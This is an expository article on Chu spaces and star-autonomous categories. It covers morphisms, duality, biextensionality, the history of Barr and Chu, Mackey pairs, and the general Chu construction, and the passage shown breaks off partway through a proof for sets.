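# The Chu Construction and Star-Autonomous Categories

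## What is a Chu space, and what must one know to follow the theory?

In mathematics, a Chu space is a rectangular matrix whose entries all come from one fixed set K, the alphabet. Its rows are its points and its columns are its states. In symbols, a Chu space over K is a triple (A, r, X), in which A is the set of points, X is the set of states, and r is a function from A × X to K, so that r(a, x) is the entry where row a meets column x. Both sets may be infinite and either may be empty: a matrix with three columns and no rows is a Chu space like any other. When K is {0, 1}, the matrix amounts to a relation between points and states, with a 1 wherever the relation holds. A small example of this kind is the matrix M, which has two points and two states, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere:

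| M | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 1 |

The definition doesn't specify what the points and states are, and the terms for them vary with the use. In the online reference work nLab, *Chu spaces, simple examples* calls the rows objects and the columns attributes, as in a table that records which things have which features. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt compares the columns to the open sets of a topological space. In Pratt (1998), *Universal topology*, the entry r(a, x) is the degree to which the point a belongs to the "open set" x.

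Michael Barr, a mathematician at McGill University, devised the construction behind Chu spaces in the 1970s while looking for categories in which every object has a dual. The definition came easily but left "a number of unpleasant details to be verified", as Barr recalls in *The Chu Construction*, and he gave these to his student Po-Hsiang Chu as a master's project. Chu's 1978 thesis became an appendix to Barr's 1979 monograph. Both worked in great generality, and the plain matrices drew little attention until the 1990s, when Pratt made them a subject of their own. Yves Lafont and Thomas Streicher had called them "games over K" in 1991; Barr suggested the name "Chu space", according to a 1994 message from Pratt. De Paiva and Pratt (2006), in their *Preface* to a journal volume on Chu spaces, list others who reached the same objects independently, including Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman,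 whose 1997 book on information flow uses "tokens" for points and "types" for states.

In work on agency, these matrices usually appear under another name, Cartesian frames. Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began a series of posts on them in 2020 with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*. Garrabrant objected that the usual models of an agent take as given the division between agent and environment and a stable set of inputs and outputs, and that they allow only one way of dividing the world into variables. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a Chu space (A, r, X) whose alphabet is W. Its points are the agent's options, its states are the environment's options, and r(a, x) is the world that results from options a and x. *Cartesian Frames*, a later exposition by Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), uses the notation (A, E, ·) for the same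 triple.

### Categories, with sets as the example

Most of the theory concerns the maps between matrices, and it is stated in the language of category theory. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, also called morphisms or maps. Arrows f: S → T and g: T → U have a composite g ∘ f: S → U. Composition is associative, and every object has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow composed with it unchanged. The standard example is Set, whose objects are sets and whose arrows are functions. Hom(S, T) denotes the collection of arrows from S to T. If S has two elements and T has three, then Hom(S, T) in Set has 3² = 9 members.

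The lecture notes *Introduction to Categories and Categorical Logic* (Abramsky and Tzevelekos, 2011) describe category theory as a generalised theory of functions, in which things are defined by composition instead of by elements. For example, an arrow i: S → T is an isomorphism if there is an arrow j: T → S such that j ∘ i is the identity on S and i ∘ j is the identity on T. In Set the isomorphisms are exactly the bijections. Because the definition does not refer to elements, it applies unchanged to groups, topological spaces and matrices.

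The opposite category Cᵒᵖ has the same objects as C and all the arrows reversed, so an arrow from S to T in Setᵒᵖ is a function from T to S. Some categories are isomorphic to their opposites, but Set is not. The empty set has exactly one function to every set, and a one-element set has exactly one function from every set. Reversing the arrows exchanges these two properties. Every function into the empty set is a bijection, since only the empty set has such a function. If Set were isomorphic to its opposite, every function out of a one-element set would therefore be a bijection, and a function from a one-element set into {0, 1} is a counterexample. So sets have no duality of this kind, but Chu spaces do.

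A functor F from one category to another sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, so that f: S → T becomes F(f): F(S) → F(T), and it preserves identities and composites. For example, given a fixed set B, there is a functor from Set to Set that sends each set S to S × B and each function f to the function taking (s, b) to (f(s), b). A more important example for Chu spaces uses a fixed set K and sends each set S to Hom(S, K), the set of all functions from S to K. A function f: S → T then yields a function from Hom(T, K) to Hom(S, K), which takes φ to φ ∘ f. Because this reverses the direction of f, the functor goes from Setᵒᵖ to Set. When K is {0, 1}, each φ in Hom(T, K) corresponds to a subset of T, and φ ∘ f corresponds to the inverse image of that subset under f.

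A product of S and T is an object P with arrows p: P → S and q: P → T such that, for any object U with arrows f: U → S and g: U → T, there is exactly one arrow from U to P whose composite with p is f and whose composite with q is g. In Set, P is the Cartesian product S × T with its projections, and the arrow from U takes u to (f(u), g(u)). Reversing every arrow in the definition gives the coproduct, an object with arrows from S and T through which any other pair of arrows from S and T to a common object factors in exactly one way. In Set, the coproduct is the disjoint union, which keeps the elements of S separate from those of T even where the sets overlap. If S has m elements and T has n, their product has mn elements and their coproduct has m + n.

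A full embedding places one category inside another without adding or losing arrows between its objects. It is a functor F that sends different objects to different objects and, for every S and T, matches the arrows from S to T one to one with the arrows from F(S) to F(T). The inclusion of finite sets, with all functions between them, into Set is a full embedding. The inclusion of sets with only injective functions is not, because Set also has non-injective functions between the same sets.

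Last comes the closed category, short for symmetric monoidal closed category. Such a category has a tensor product ⊗, which combines any two objects into a third, and a unit object I. The tensor is associative and commutative, and I ⊗ A is the same as A, in each case up to isomorphisms that fit together consistently. It also has an internal hom, which for any objects B and C is an object B ⊸ C that plays the part of the arrows from B to C inside the category itself. The link between the two is the condition

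Hom(A ⊗ B, C) ≅ Hom(A, B ⊸ C),

where the bijection is natural, meaning that it is compatible with every arrow by which one might replace A, B or C. In Set the tensor is the Cartesian product, the unit is a one-element set, and B ⊸ C is simply the set of functions from B to C. The bijection is then what programmers call currying: a function of two arguments is the same thing as a function of the first argument whose values are functions of the second. If A and C have two elements each and B has three, there are 2⁶ = 64 functions from A × B to C, and 8² = 64 functions from A to the eight-element set B ⊸ C. Sets are a slightly misleading example in one respect, because their tensor happens to be their product. For vector spaces of dimensions 2 and 3 the usual tensor has dimension 6, while the product has dimension 5.

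Currying the matrix r: A × X → K gives a function from A to X ⊸ K, which assigns to each point its row, or a function from X to A ⊸ K, which assigns to each state its column. De Paiva and Pratt also define Chu spaces for an arbitrary closed category, with an arrow A ⊗ X → K in place of r.

### Morphisms and duals

A morphism from (A, r, X) to (B, s, Y) is a pair of functions that run in opposite directions, g: A → B on points and h: Y → X on states. The pair must satisfy the adjointness condition

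r(a, h(y)) = s(g(a), y) for every a in A and every y in Y.

Both sides are elements of K. The left side is the first matrix's entry at a and h(y), where h maps the state y back to a state of the first space. The right side is the second matrix's entry at g(a) and y, where g maps the point a forward to a point of the second space. These two entries must be equal.

Pratt's comparison with topology explains the change of direction. A function g between topological spaces is continuous if the inverse image of every open set y is open. A point a lies in that inverse image exactly when g(a) lies in y, which is the adjointness condition for K = {0, 1}. Chu spaces keep this condition but do not require unions and finite intersections of open sets to be open, and they allow more than two degrees of membership.

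Pulling a column y of the target matrix back along g gives a new column whose entry in each row a is the entry of y in row g(a). If (g, h) is a morphism, h(y) is a state of the source at which this new column occurs. A function g on points is therefore part of a morphism exactly when every column of the target pulls back to a column of the source, which is quick to check for small matrices.

Suppose that a second morphism (g′, h′) leads from (B, s, Y) to a third Chu space (C, t, Z). The composite is (g′ ∘ g, h ∘ h′), with the backward functions in the reverse order, and two applications of the condition show that it is again a morphism:

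r(a, h(h′(z))) = s(g(a), h′(z)) = t(g′(g(a)), z).

The identity morphism is the pair of identity functions, and composition is associative because composition of functions is associative. Chu spaces over K and their morphisms thus form a category, Chu(Set, K). A morphism is an isomorphism when g and h are both bijections, since their inverses then also satisfy the adjointness condition. In terms of matrices, two Chu spaces are isomorphic if relabelling and reordering the rows and columns of the first gives the second.

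The dual of (A, r, X) is its transpose, (A, r, X)* = (X, r*, A), where r*(x, a) = r(a, x), so points and states swap roles. A morphism (g, h) from (A, r, X) to (B, s, Y) becomes a morphism (h, g) from (B, s, Y)* to (A, r, X)*, and its adjointness condition is the original equation with the two sides swapped. Transposing twice restores the original matrix exactly. Transposition is therefore an isomorphism between Chu(Set, K) and its opposite, a property that Set lacks. Chu(Set, K) is also closed, with an internal hom from which one can recover the dual, and this combination makes it what Barr called a star-autonomous category.

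### Morphisms to and from M

Let the one-row matrix (1 0) have the point p and the states u and v, with entry 1 at u and 0 at v. A morphism from this matrix into M consists of a choice of g(p), either a₁ or a₂, and one of the four functions h from {x₁, x₂} to {u, v}. Of the eight pairs, only two satisfy the adjointness condition. If g(p) = a₁, then row a₁ of M is 1, 0, so h must send x₁ to u, where the entry is 1, and x₂ to v, where it is 0. If g(p) = a₂, the row is 0, 1, so h must send x₁ to v and x₂ to u.

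The matrix (1 0) is a single row in which each element of K appears once. A morphism from this row to any Chu space over K amounts to a choice of a point in that space, as Devarajan, Hughes and colleagues (1999) observe in *Full completeness of the multiplicative linear logic of Chu spaces*. If g picks the point a, the condition on morphisms forces h to send each state x to the position in the row whose entry is r(a, x). By transposition, a morphism from a Chu space to the single column with entries 1 and 0 amounts to a choice of a state in that space.

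There is no morphism in the other direction, from M to (1 0). Both points of M would have to go to p, so the target's two columns, a single 1 and a single 0, would pull back to a column of two 1s and a column of two 0s, and M has neither.

The one-entry matrix (1) has no morphism to or from M. Call its point q and its state z. A morphism from (1) to M would send q to some row of M, and h would send both x₁ and x₂ to z, the only state of (1). Both entries of that row would then equal 1, but each row of M contains a 0. A morphism from M to (1) would send both points of M to q and would send z to a column of M whose entries were both 1, but each column also contains a 0. In Set, by contrast, a function from S to T exists unless T is empty and S is not. If two Chu spaces have no empty sets of points or states, a morphism between them requires their matrices to share at least one entry, because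 the common value in the adjointness condition appears in both. Sharing an entry is not sufficient, since M and (1) both contain a 1 and have no morphism between them.

There are sixteen pairs of functions from M to itself, and again only two are morphisms. The condition is that h(xⱼ) = xᵢ exactly when g(aᵢ) = aⱼ, so g is a bijection and h acts on the subscripts as its inverse. One morphism is the identity. The other swaps both the rows and the columns, and composing this swap with either of the two morphisms from (1 0) into M gives the other of those two. M is also isomorphic to its dual, because transposing a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere leaves it unchanged.

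### Repeated rows and columns

Two different points of a Chu space can have the same row, and two different states can have the same column. A Chu space without such duplicates is called biextensional. Equivalently, the two curried forms of its matrix, which send each point to its row and each state to its column, are both injective. The biextensional collapse of a Chu space merges all points with equal rows into one and all states with equal columns into one. The smaller matrix is well defined because merged points agree in every column and merged states agree in every row. One round of merging is enough, because two rows that differ in some column still differ after that column is merged with its copies.

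The sixteen 2 × 2 matrices over {0, 1} fall into seven isomorphism classes. Three are biextensional: the matrix with a single 1, the matrix with a single 0, and M. The other four collapse to smaller matrices. The matrix of all 1s collapses to (1), and the matrix of all 0s collapses to (0). The matrix with two rows equal to (1 0) collapses to one such row, and the matrix with a row of 1s above a row of 0s collapses to a single column.

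Two Chu spaces are biextensionally equivalent if their collapses are isomorphic. This relation is looser than isomorphism. For example, let M′ be M with a second copy of its first row. M′ has three points and M has two, so they are not isomorphic, but M′ collapses to M. For Cartesian frames, Garrabrant and colleagues generally treat equivalent matrices as the same, because two acts with the same outcome in every environment are the same act to the agent. Whether that is right depends on what the rows are for. If the points are the elements of a structure one wants to represent, merging two of them changes the structure.

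Duplicate rows and columns also affect morphisms. There are two morphisms from M to M′ whose backward function is the identity on states, and they differ only in which copy of the first row they assign to a₁. This cannot happen if the target has no repeated rows, because h determines the row of g(a) through the adjointness condition, and only one point has that row. Likewise, if the source has no repeated columns, g determines h. So each function in a morphism between biextensional Chu spaces determines the other.

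## What is a star-autonomous category, and why did Barr want one?

Michael Barr spent the academic year 1975–76 on sabbatical at the ETH in Zürich, studying duality in categories. Many familiar dualities connect two different categories. For example, Boolean algebras are dual to topological spaces called Stone spaces, and compact abelian groups are dual to discrete ones. Barr wanted a category that is dual to itself, as Chu(Set, K) is under transposition.

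Self-duality by itself is easy to get. Any category V gives a self-dual category whose objects are pairs of objects of V and whose arrows run forward on the first member of a pair and backward on the second. Exchanging the two members reverses every arrow. Barr therefore added two requirements. The category should have an internal hom, and the dual of an object A should be A ⊸ ⊥ for one fixed object ⊥. The dual of a vector space has this form, since it is the space of linear maps from the vector space to the scalars.

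### Finite groups, locally compact groups and semilattices

The category of finite abelian groups is self-dual. The dual A* of a group A consists of its characters, the homomorphisms from A to the circle group ℝ/ℤ (the real numbers modulo 1, under addition), and A** is isomorphic to A. The category also has an internal hom, because the homomorphisms from A to B form a finite abelian group under pointwise addition. But the circle group is infinite, so it is not in the category, and no finite abelian group D can replace it as the dualizing object. For any such D, there is a prime p that does not divide the order of D, so the only homomorphism from ℤ/p to D is zero. The dual of ℤ/p with respect to D is therefore trivial, so the double dual is also trivial and cannot be isomorphic to ℤ/p.

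One remedy is to include the circle by using locally compact abelian groups, which are abelian topological groups in which every point has a compact neighbourhood. Examples are the finite abelian groups, the integers, the real line and the circle. Characters must now be continuous, and every group is again isomorphic to its double dual. For example, a character of ℤ can send 1 to any point on the circle, so ℤ* is the circle. The continuous homomorphisms from the circle to itself are the multiplications by integers, so the dual of the circle is ℤ.

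This category has a dualizing object, but its internal hom is not defined everywhere. Barr found no systematic way to give the group of continuous homomorphisms a locally compact topology with the properties he wanted. For example, let A be the discrete group of integer sequences with only finitely many nonzero terms. A homomorphism from A to ℝ can take any real value on each of the infinitely many generators, so these homomorphisms form a product of infinitely many copies of ℝ. In the product topology, which is the usual one here, every neighbourhood of zero contains whole lines, so none is compact.

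Complete semilattices already met all the requirements. A complete semilattice is an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound, or supremum. The arrows are the functions that preserve suprema. The internal hom X ⊸ Y is the set of these functions, with f ≤ g when f(x) ≤ g(x) for every x. The dualizing object is the set {0, 1} with 0 < 1. Take a supremum-preserving function f from X to {0, 1}, and let m be the supremum of the elements that f sends to 0. Then f(m) = 0, so f(x) = 0 exactly when x ≤ m. There is one such f for each m in X, and a larger m gives a smaller f. So X ⊸ {0, 1} is X with its order reversed, as nLab's *star-autonomous category* also describes. Reversing the order again restores X.

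### Two definitions and a proof that they agree

A star-autonomous category, in the first form of the definition, is a closed category with a dualizing object ⊥. The isomorphism between an object and its double dual has to be a particular arrow. In any closed category the identity on A ⊸ ⊥ corresponds, under the bijection that links tensor and hom, to an evaluation arrow (A ⊸ ⊥) ⊗ A → ⊥. Swapping the two factors and applying the bijection again gives an arrow

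d: A → (A ⊸ ⊥) ⊸ ⊥.

When objects have elements, d sends each element a of A to the map that takes φ to φ(a). The object ⊥ is dualizing when d is an isomorphism for every A.

The second form makes no mention of an internal hom. It starts from a category with a commutative tensor product and a unit I, together with a functor that sends each A to an object A* and each arrow f: A → B to an arrow f*: B* → A*. This functor must satisfy two conditions:

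(i) f ↦ f* is a bijection from Hom(A, B) to Hom(B*, A*);

(ii) there is a natural bijection Hom(A ⊗ B, C*) ≅ Hom(A, (B ⊗ C)*).

To pass from the first form to the second, put A* = A ⊸ ⊥. Moving objects across the hom gives condition (ii):

Hom(A ⊗ B, C ⊸ ⊥) ≅ Hom(A ⊗ B ⊗ C, ⊥) ≅ Hom(A, (B ⊗ C) ⊸ ⊥).

For condition (i), use the isomorphism d between B and B**:

Hom(A, B) ≅ Hom(A, B**) ≅ Hom(A ⊗ B*, ⊥) ≅ Hom(B*, A*).

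When A = B, this chain takes the identity on B to d and then to the identity on B*. Since every step is natural in A, the chain takes any f to f*, as condition (i) requires.

The other direction takes a little more work. Put ⊥ = I*. Condition (ii) with C = I becomes Hom(A ⊗ B, ⊥) ≅ Hom(A, B*), so B* has the defining property of B ⊸ ⊥. Because the tensor is commutative, it follows that

Hom(A, B*) ≅ Hom(A ⊗ B, ⊥) ≅ Hom(B, A*).

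Now replace A by A* and B by A in this bijection between Hom(A, B*) and Hom(B, A*). The identity on A* then corresponds to an arrow from A to A**, and this arrow is d. To show that it is an isomorphism, take any object X and combine condition (i) with the same bijection:

Hom(X, A) ≅ Hom(A*, X*) ≅ Hom(X, A**).

For X = A, the identity on A goes to the identity on A* and then to d. By naturality, the combined bijection sends every f: X → A to d ∘ f, so composition with d is a bijection for every X. Taking X = A** gives an arrow g with d ∘ g equal to the identity. Then d ∘ g ∘ d = d, so g ∘ d is the identity on A and d is an isomorphism. Finally, we define B ⊸ C as (B ⊗ C*)*. By condition (ii), Hom(A, (B ⊗ C*)*) ≅ Hom(A ⊗ B, C**) ≅ Hom(A ⊗ B, C), so the category is closed and the two definitions agree.

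In *Non-symmetric ∗-autonomous categories*, Barr (1995) proves, without assuming that the tensor is commutative, that four definitions are equivalent. A ⊗ B and B ⊗ A may then differ, so there are two internal homs, and an object's left and right duals can differ.

### Recovering the tensor from hom and dual

In a star-autonomous category the tensor, the internal hom and the dual are not independent. The objects A ⊸ (B ⊸ ⊥) and (A ⊗ B) ⊸ ⊥ are isomorphic, because an arrow from any X into either amounts to an arrow X ⊗ A ⊗ B → ⊥. Hence A ⊸ B* ≅ (A ⊗ B)*, and taking duals of both sides gives

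A ⊗ B ≅ (A ⊸ B*)*.

One can also take this formula as the definition of the tensor. Barr (2000), in *On ∗-autonomous categories of topological vector spaces*, begins with only a hom and a dual, where the hom satisfies A ⊸ (B ⊸ C) ≅ B ⊸ (A ⊸ C) and A ⊸ B ≅ B* ⊸ A*. If A ⊗ B means (A ⊸ B*)*, then

(A ⊗ B) ⊸ C ≅ C* ⊸ (A ⊸ B*) ≅ A ⊸ (C* ⊸ B*) ≅ A ⊸ (B ⊸ C).

The first and last steps reverse a hom by taking duals, and the middle step exchanges two arguments. The result is the currying property that a tensor must have. This was useful to Barr because once he guessed the internal hom of a new category, he immediately had a candidate for its tensor.

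Duality also produces a second way of combining two objects, called par and written ⅋:

A ⅋ B = (A* ⊗ B*)*.

The unit of par is ⊥, and the internal hom is A ⊸ B ≅ A* ⅋ B. An example from nLab shows how different tensor and par can be. Let the objects of a category be the numbers from 0 to 1, with a single arrow from x to y exactly when x ≤ y. Let x ⊗ y = max(x + y − 1, 0) and ⊥ = 0. The tensor unit is 1, and x ⊸ y = min(1 − x + y, 1). So x* = x ⊸ 0 = 1 − x, and taking the dual twice returns x. Par is x ⅋ y = min(x + y, 1). For 0.5 and 0.7, the tensor is 0.2 and the par is 1.

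### Why infinite-dimensional vector spaces fail

The finite-dimensional vector spaces over a field k, with the usual tensor product, form a star-autonomous category whose dualizing object is k. The internal hom V ⊸ W is the space of linear maps from V to W, and V* is the space of linear functionals on V. If V has dimension n, so do V* and V**. The arrow d sends v to the functional φ ↦ φ(v). It is injective because for every nonzero v some functional is nonzero at v, and an injective linear map between spaces of the same finite dimension is an isomorphism. We can check the formula for the tensor by counting dimensions. If V and W have dimensions 2 and 3, then V ⊸ W* consists of 3 × 2 matrices and has dimension 6, as do its dual and V ⊗ W.

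Infinite-dimensional spaces still have an internal hom, and d is still injective, but d is no longer surjective. Let V be the space of sequences in k with finitely many nonzero terms. A functional on V can take any value on each basis vector, so V* is the space of all sequences b = (b₁, b₂, …), and a vector a of V acts on it by the finite sum a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + ⋯. By extending a basis, we can define a functional on V* that is zero on every sequence with finitely many nonzero terms and 1 on the constant sequence (1, 1, 1, …). No vector a acts this way, because a would have to be zero on the sequence with a single 1 in place i, which gives aᵢ = 0 for every i, and the zero vector does not send the constant sequence to 1.

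Replacing k with another space D would not give a dualizing object either. The dual of k would be k ⊸ D, which is D, and its double dual would be D ⊸ D. This has dimension 1 only when D does, and D is then isomorphic to k. The category of all vector spaces therefore has no dualizing object.

In the example, V is a sum of infinitely many copies of k and V* is a product of them, but the dual of the product is larger than the sum. Barr (1999), in *∗-Autonomous categories*, identifies this as the general obstacle, because a duality that comes from an internal hom has to turn products into sums. Something must therefore limit the maps out of an infinite product, and a topology is a natural way to do it. Let φ be a continuous linear functional on the product of infinitely many copies of ℝ. The set where |φ| < 1 is open and contains 0, so there is a finite set of places such that it contains every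 sequence whose terms vanish there. These sequences form a linear subspace, and φ maps it to a subspace of ℝ inside the interval from −1 to 1, which can only be {0}. Hence φ depends on finitely many coordinates, and the continuous functionals on the product are exactly the members of the sum.

### When tensor and par coincide

For finite-dimensional vector spaces, (V ⊗ W)* is naturally isomorphic to V* ⊗ W*, so tensor and par coincide and V ⊸ W is V* ⊗ W. These spaces form a compact closed category, which means that every object A has a dual A* with arrows I → A ⊗ A* and A* ⊗ A → I. The composites they give, A → A ⊗ A* ⊗ A → A and A* → A* ⊗ A ⊗ A* → A*, must both be identities.

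For a vector space with basis e₁, …, eₙ and dual basis e₁*, …, eₙ*, the first arrow sends 1 to the sum of the eᵢ ⊗ eᵢ*, and the second evaluates a functional at a vector. Applied to v, the two steps give the sum of the eᵢ*(v)eᵢ, which is v written out in the basis. In infinite dimensions, the sum in the first arrow would have infinitely many terms, but an element of a tensor product is always a finite sum.

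Sets and relations form another compact closed category, and the sets may be infinite. An arrow from S to T is a subset of S × T, the tensor of two sets is their Cartesian product, and every set is its own dual, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Autonomous category* notes. Reversing a relation gives its dual arrow.

Every compact closed category is star-autonomous, with the unit as dualizing object. Conversely, a star-autonomous category in which (A ⊗ B)* is naturally isomorphic to A* ⊗ B* is compact closed. Fritz (2023) looked for a published proof in *From *-autonomous to compact closed*, an online discussion among category theorists, and traced it to a theorem of Albrecht Dold and Dieter Puppe. A star-autonomous category whose dualizing object is the unit need not be compact closed. In the same discussion, Mike Shulman gives the counterexample Chu(Set, 1), the category of Chu spaces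 over a one-letter alphabet. In a general star-autonomous category, the two arrows of a compact closed category take the weaker forms I → A ⅋ A* and A* ⊗ A → ⊥, which use different products.

A star-autonomous structure also depends on which dualizing object one picks. For example, the real numbers form a monoidal category, with an arrow from x to y when x ≤ y and addition as the tensor. The internal hom x ⊸ y is y − x. Any real number r can serve as the dualizing object, with x* = r − x. The par of x and y is then x + y − r, which equals their tensor only when r = 0.

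### Mackey's pairs

By the end of his year in Zürich, Barr had a few examples. One was a category of topological abelian groups that contains all the locally compact ones, with the circle as dualizing object. Another consisted of certain topological vector spaces. While studying these spaces, he read several textbooks that all used a device called a pair. A pair consists of two vector spaces E and E′ and a pairing, which is a function that assigns a scalar ⟨v, w⟩ to each v in E and w in E′ and is linear in each argument. In the language of Chu spaces, a pair is a matrix whose points and states both form vector spaces.

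The pairs go back to George Mackey, who completed a doctoral thesis under Marshall Stone at Harvard in 1942. Different topologies on an infinite-dimensional vector space can have the same continuous linear functionals. Mackey took two real vector spaces V and W in perfect duality, so that each acts as a space of functionals on the other, and asked which locally convex topologies on V have exactly the members of W as their continuous functionals. *George W. Mackey* (Moore, 2016) explains that there was obviously a weakest such topology. Mackey proved that there is also a strongest, and that all the others lie between the two.

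In a pair (E, E′), E′ consists of the functionals on E that we choose to count as continuous. The dual of the pair is (E′, E), so taking the dual twice returns the original pair and introduces no unwanted functionals. Let E again be the space of sequences with finitely many nonzero terms, now over the real numbers. If we pair E with the space of all real sequences, the points of the dual are all real sequences. If we instead pair E with itself, by ⟨a, b⟩ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + ⋯, the pair is its own dual.

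Barr had assumed that Alexander Grothendieck invented the pairs, because they looked like his kind of construction, "although he might have made a category of it". Barr later found the source in Mackey's thesis, which he identifies with Mackey (1945), *On infinite-dimensional linear spaces*. Mackey's version was slightly less symmetric than the modern one, because in a pair (E, F) he allowed nonzero vectors of E on which every functional in F is zero. The dual was F paired with the quotient of E by those vectors. Mackey did not define a category of pairs. In Barr's reading, Mackey may have meant the set of functionals to replace the topology altogether, but later authors treated pairs as a tool for studying topological spaces.

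A pair is non-singular if every nonzero vector on either side has a nonzero pairing with some vector on the other. In the 2000 paper, Barr showed that the category of non-singular pairs is star-autonomous and is equivalent to two categories of topological vector spaces. One consists of the spaces with the weakest topology for their set of continuous linear functionals, and the other of those with the strongest, now called the Mackey topology. Both categories are therefore star-autonomous, and both include infinite-dimensional spaces.

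### From Chu's thesis to linear logic

In the late 1970s Barr was preparing a monograph on the new categories and had a theory with very few examples. Barr's 1999 paper lists seven starting points, among them vector spaces, abelian groups, semilattices and the unit balls of Banach spaces. In most cases he began with a small category with a duality, embedded it in a larger category without one, and looked for a self-dual category in between. The arguments were difficult and depended on the details of each case, and it was hard to tell which objects the resulting category contained.

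Barr then wondered whether the pairs from the textbooks had an internal hom. Finding one was "surprisingly easy", and the work used no special properties of vector spaces. Any closed category with pullbacks, a kind of limit that most familiar categories have, seemed to work equally well, and any of its objects could replace the scalars. Chu's thesis verified this and, in Barr's words, expanded the known examples "from six to infinity". The appendix drawn from the thesis takes up about 35 of the 144 pages of Barr (1979), *∗-Autonomous Categories*.

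The appendix attracted little interest, even from Barr. In *The separated extensional Chu category*, he admits that the construction seemed to him at the time "too-simple-to-be-interesting". It had shown that star-autonomous categories were plentiful, but it was so general that further use looked unlikely. Barr did not check whether the categories he had built by hand were related to those the construction produced from the same material. For instance, he never compared his category of topological abelian groups with the pairs of abelian groups whose pairing takes values in the circle. He later called this a mistake, and in the 1990s the comparison became his main method for simplifying the theory. By his account, both the construction and the general idea of a star-autonomous category were more or less forgotten for eight years.

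Renewed interest in star-autonomous categories came from outside category theory. In 1987 Barr learned of linear logic, a system devised by the French logician Jean-Yves Girard and used to reason about resources. Barr no longer remembers how he heard of it, but thinks his colleague Robert Seely must have lectured on it in Montreal that spring. Star-autonomous categories provide models of this logic, with tensor and par interpreting its two multiplicative connectives. That summer Barr took a copy of the 1979 monograph to a meeting at the University of Colorado and gave it to Girard. Logicians and theoretical computer scientists now had a reason to want star-autonomous categories, and Chu's appendix gave them an easy way to construct them.

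## How does the Chu construction make a closed category self-dual?

Barr found the internal hom for pairs of vector spaces by first guessing its points and leaving its states unknown. A map from a pair (A, X) to a pair (B, Y) is a morphism of Chu spaces whose two functions are linear. These maps form a vector space, which was the natural candidate for the points. For the tensor product, he guessed that the points were A ⊗ B and again left the states unknown.

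Let 𝒜 be the pair (A, X) and ℬ the pair (B, Y), and write [𝒜, ℬ] for the space of maps from 𝒜 to ℬ. The two guesses are

𝒜 ⊸ ℬ = ([𝒜, ℬ], ?) and 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ = (A ⊗ B, ??).

In every star-autonomous category, 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ is (𝒜 ⊸ ℬ*)*. The dual of a pair has the same two members in the opposite order, so

𝒜 ⊗ ℬ = (𝒜 ⊸ ℬ*)* = ([𝒜, ℬ*], ?)* = (?, [𝒜, ℬ*]).

Hence the states of 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ must be the maps from 𝒜 to ℬ*. The same identity in the form 𝒜 ⊸ ℬ = (𝒜 ⊗ ℬ*)* settles the other unknown:

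𝒜 ⊸ ℬ = (A ⊗ Y, ??)* = (??, A ⊗ Y).

The states of 𝒜 ⊸ ℬ must be A ⊗ Y. This calculation assumes that a star-autonomous structure exists, so it cannot prove that one does. Barr calls the formulas suggestive and says that, amazingly, they do work.

### Pullbacks and the general definition

To repeat this in another closed category V, we need an object of V to take the place of the set [𝒜, ℬ]. For Chu spaces, [𝒜, ℬ] is a set of pairs of functions that satisfy an equation, and the categorical version of such a set is a pullback. The pullback of two functions u: S → U and v: T → U is the set of pairs (s, t) in S × T with u(s) = v(t). For example, let S and T both be {1, 2, 3}, and let u and v send each number to its parity. The pullback contains five of the nine pairs: (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1), (3, 3) and (2, 2). If U has only one element, every pair satisfies the equation, so the pullback is the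 product S × T.

In a general category, the pullback of u and v is an object P with arrows to S and T whose composites with u and v are equal. P must also be universal, meaning that for any object Q with arrows Q → S and Q → T that agree in U, exactly one arrow Q → P gives those two arrows when composed with P → S and P → T. An arrow into P is therefore the same thing as a pair of arrows, one to S and one to T, that agree in U.

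Let V be a closed category with pullbacks and unit I, and let d be any object of V. The objects of Chu(V, d) are the triples (A, r, X), where A and X are objects of V and r is an arrow from A ⊗ X to d. *A BV-Category of Spacetime Interventions* (2025) describes such a triple as an object, a dual for it, and a chosen "inner product" between them. A morphism from 𝒜 = (A, r, X) to ℬ = (B, s, Y) is a pair of arrows g: A → B and h: Y → X for which the composites

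A ⊗ Y → A ⊗ X → d and A ⊗ Y → B ⊗ Y → d

are equal. The first composite uses h and then r, and the second uses g and then s. When V is Set and d is K, this is the adjointness condition for Chu spaces. The dual 𝒜* is (X, r*, A), where r* swaps the two factors and then applies r.

So far the definition has not used pullbacks, and Chu(V, d) is already self-dual. Pullbacks come in with the internal hom, whose points are the pullback of the two arrows

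A ⊸ B → (A ⊗ Y) ⊸ d ← Y ⊸ X.

In terms of elements, the arrow on the left turns g into the function that takes (a, y) to s(g(a), y), and the arrow on the right turns h into the function that takes (a, y) to r(a, h(y)). Their pullback therefore consists of the pairs (g, h) that satisfy the adjointness condition, and we again write it as [𝒜, ℬ]. The whole structure is as follows:

| Object | Points | States |
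|---|---|---|
| 𝒜* | X | A |
| tensor unit | I | d |
| dualizing object ⊥ | d | I |
| 𝒜 ⊸ ℬ | [𝒜, ℬ] | A ⊗ Y |
| 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ | A ⊗ B | [𝒜, ℬ*] |

The pairings for the unit and for ⊥ are the standard isomorphisms I ⊗ d ≅ d and d ⊗ I ≅ d. The pairing for 𝒜 ⊸ ℬ takes (g, h) and (a, y) to r(a, h(y)), which equals s(g(a), y), and the pairing for the tensor works the same way.

The objects can also be described by currying r into an arrow A → X ⊸ d, which for a Chu space sends each point to its row. Pavlović (1993) observed in *Chu I* that this makes Chu(V, d) a comma category, a standard construction whose objects are arrows of a given form, and used this to find a universal property of the Chu construction.

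### The proof for sets

We now prove that Chu(Set, K) is star-autonomous. Let 𝒞 = (C, t, Z) be a third Chu space. The points of ℬ ⊸ 𝒞 are the morphisms (g, h) from ℬ to 𝒞, and its states are the pairs (b, z). The entry at (g, h) and (b, z) is s(b, h(z)), which equals t(g(b), z). The points of 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ are the pairs (a, b). Its states are the morphisms from 𝒜 to ℬ*, which are pairs of functions φ: A → Y and ψ: B → X with r(a, ψ(b)) = s(b, φ(a)) for all a and b. This common value is the entry of 𝒜 ⊗ ℬ at (a, b) and (φ, ψ).

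The main step is the bijection

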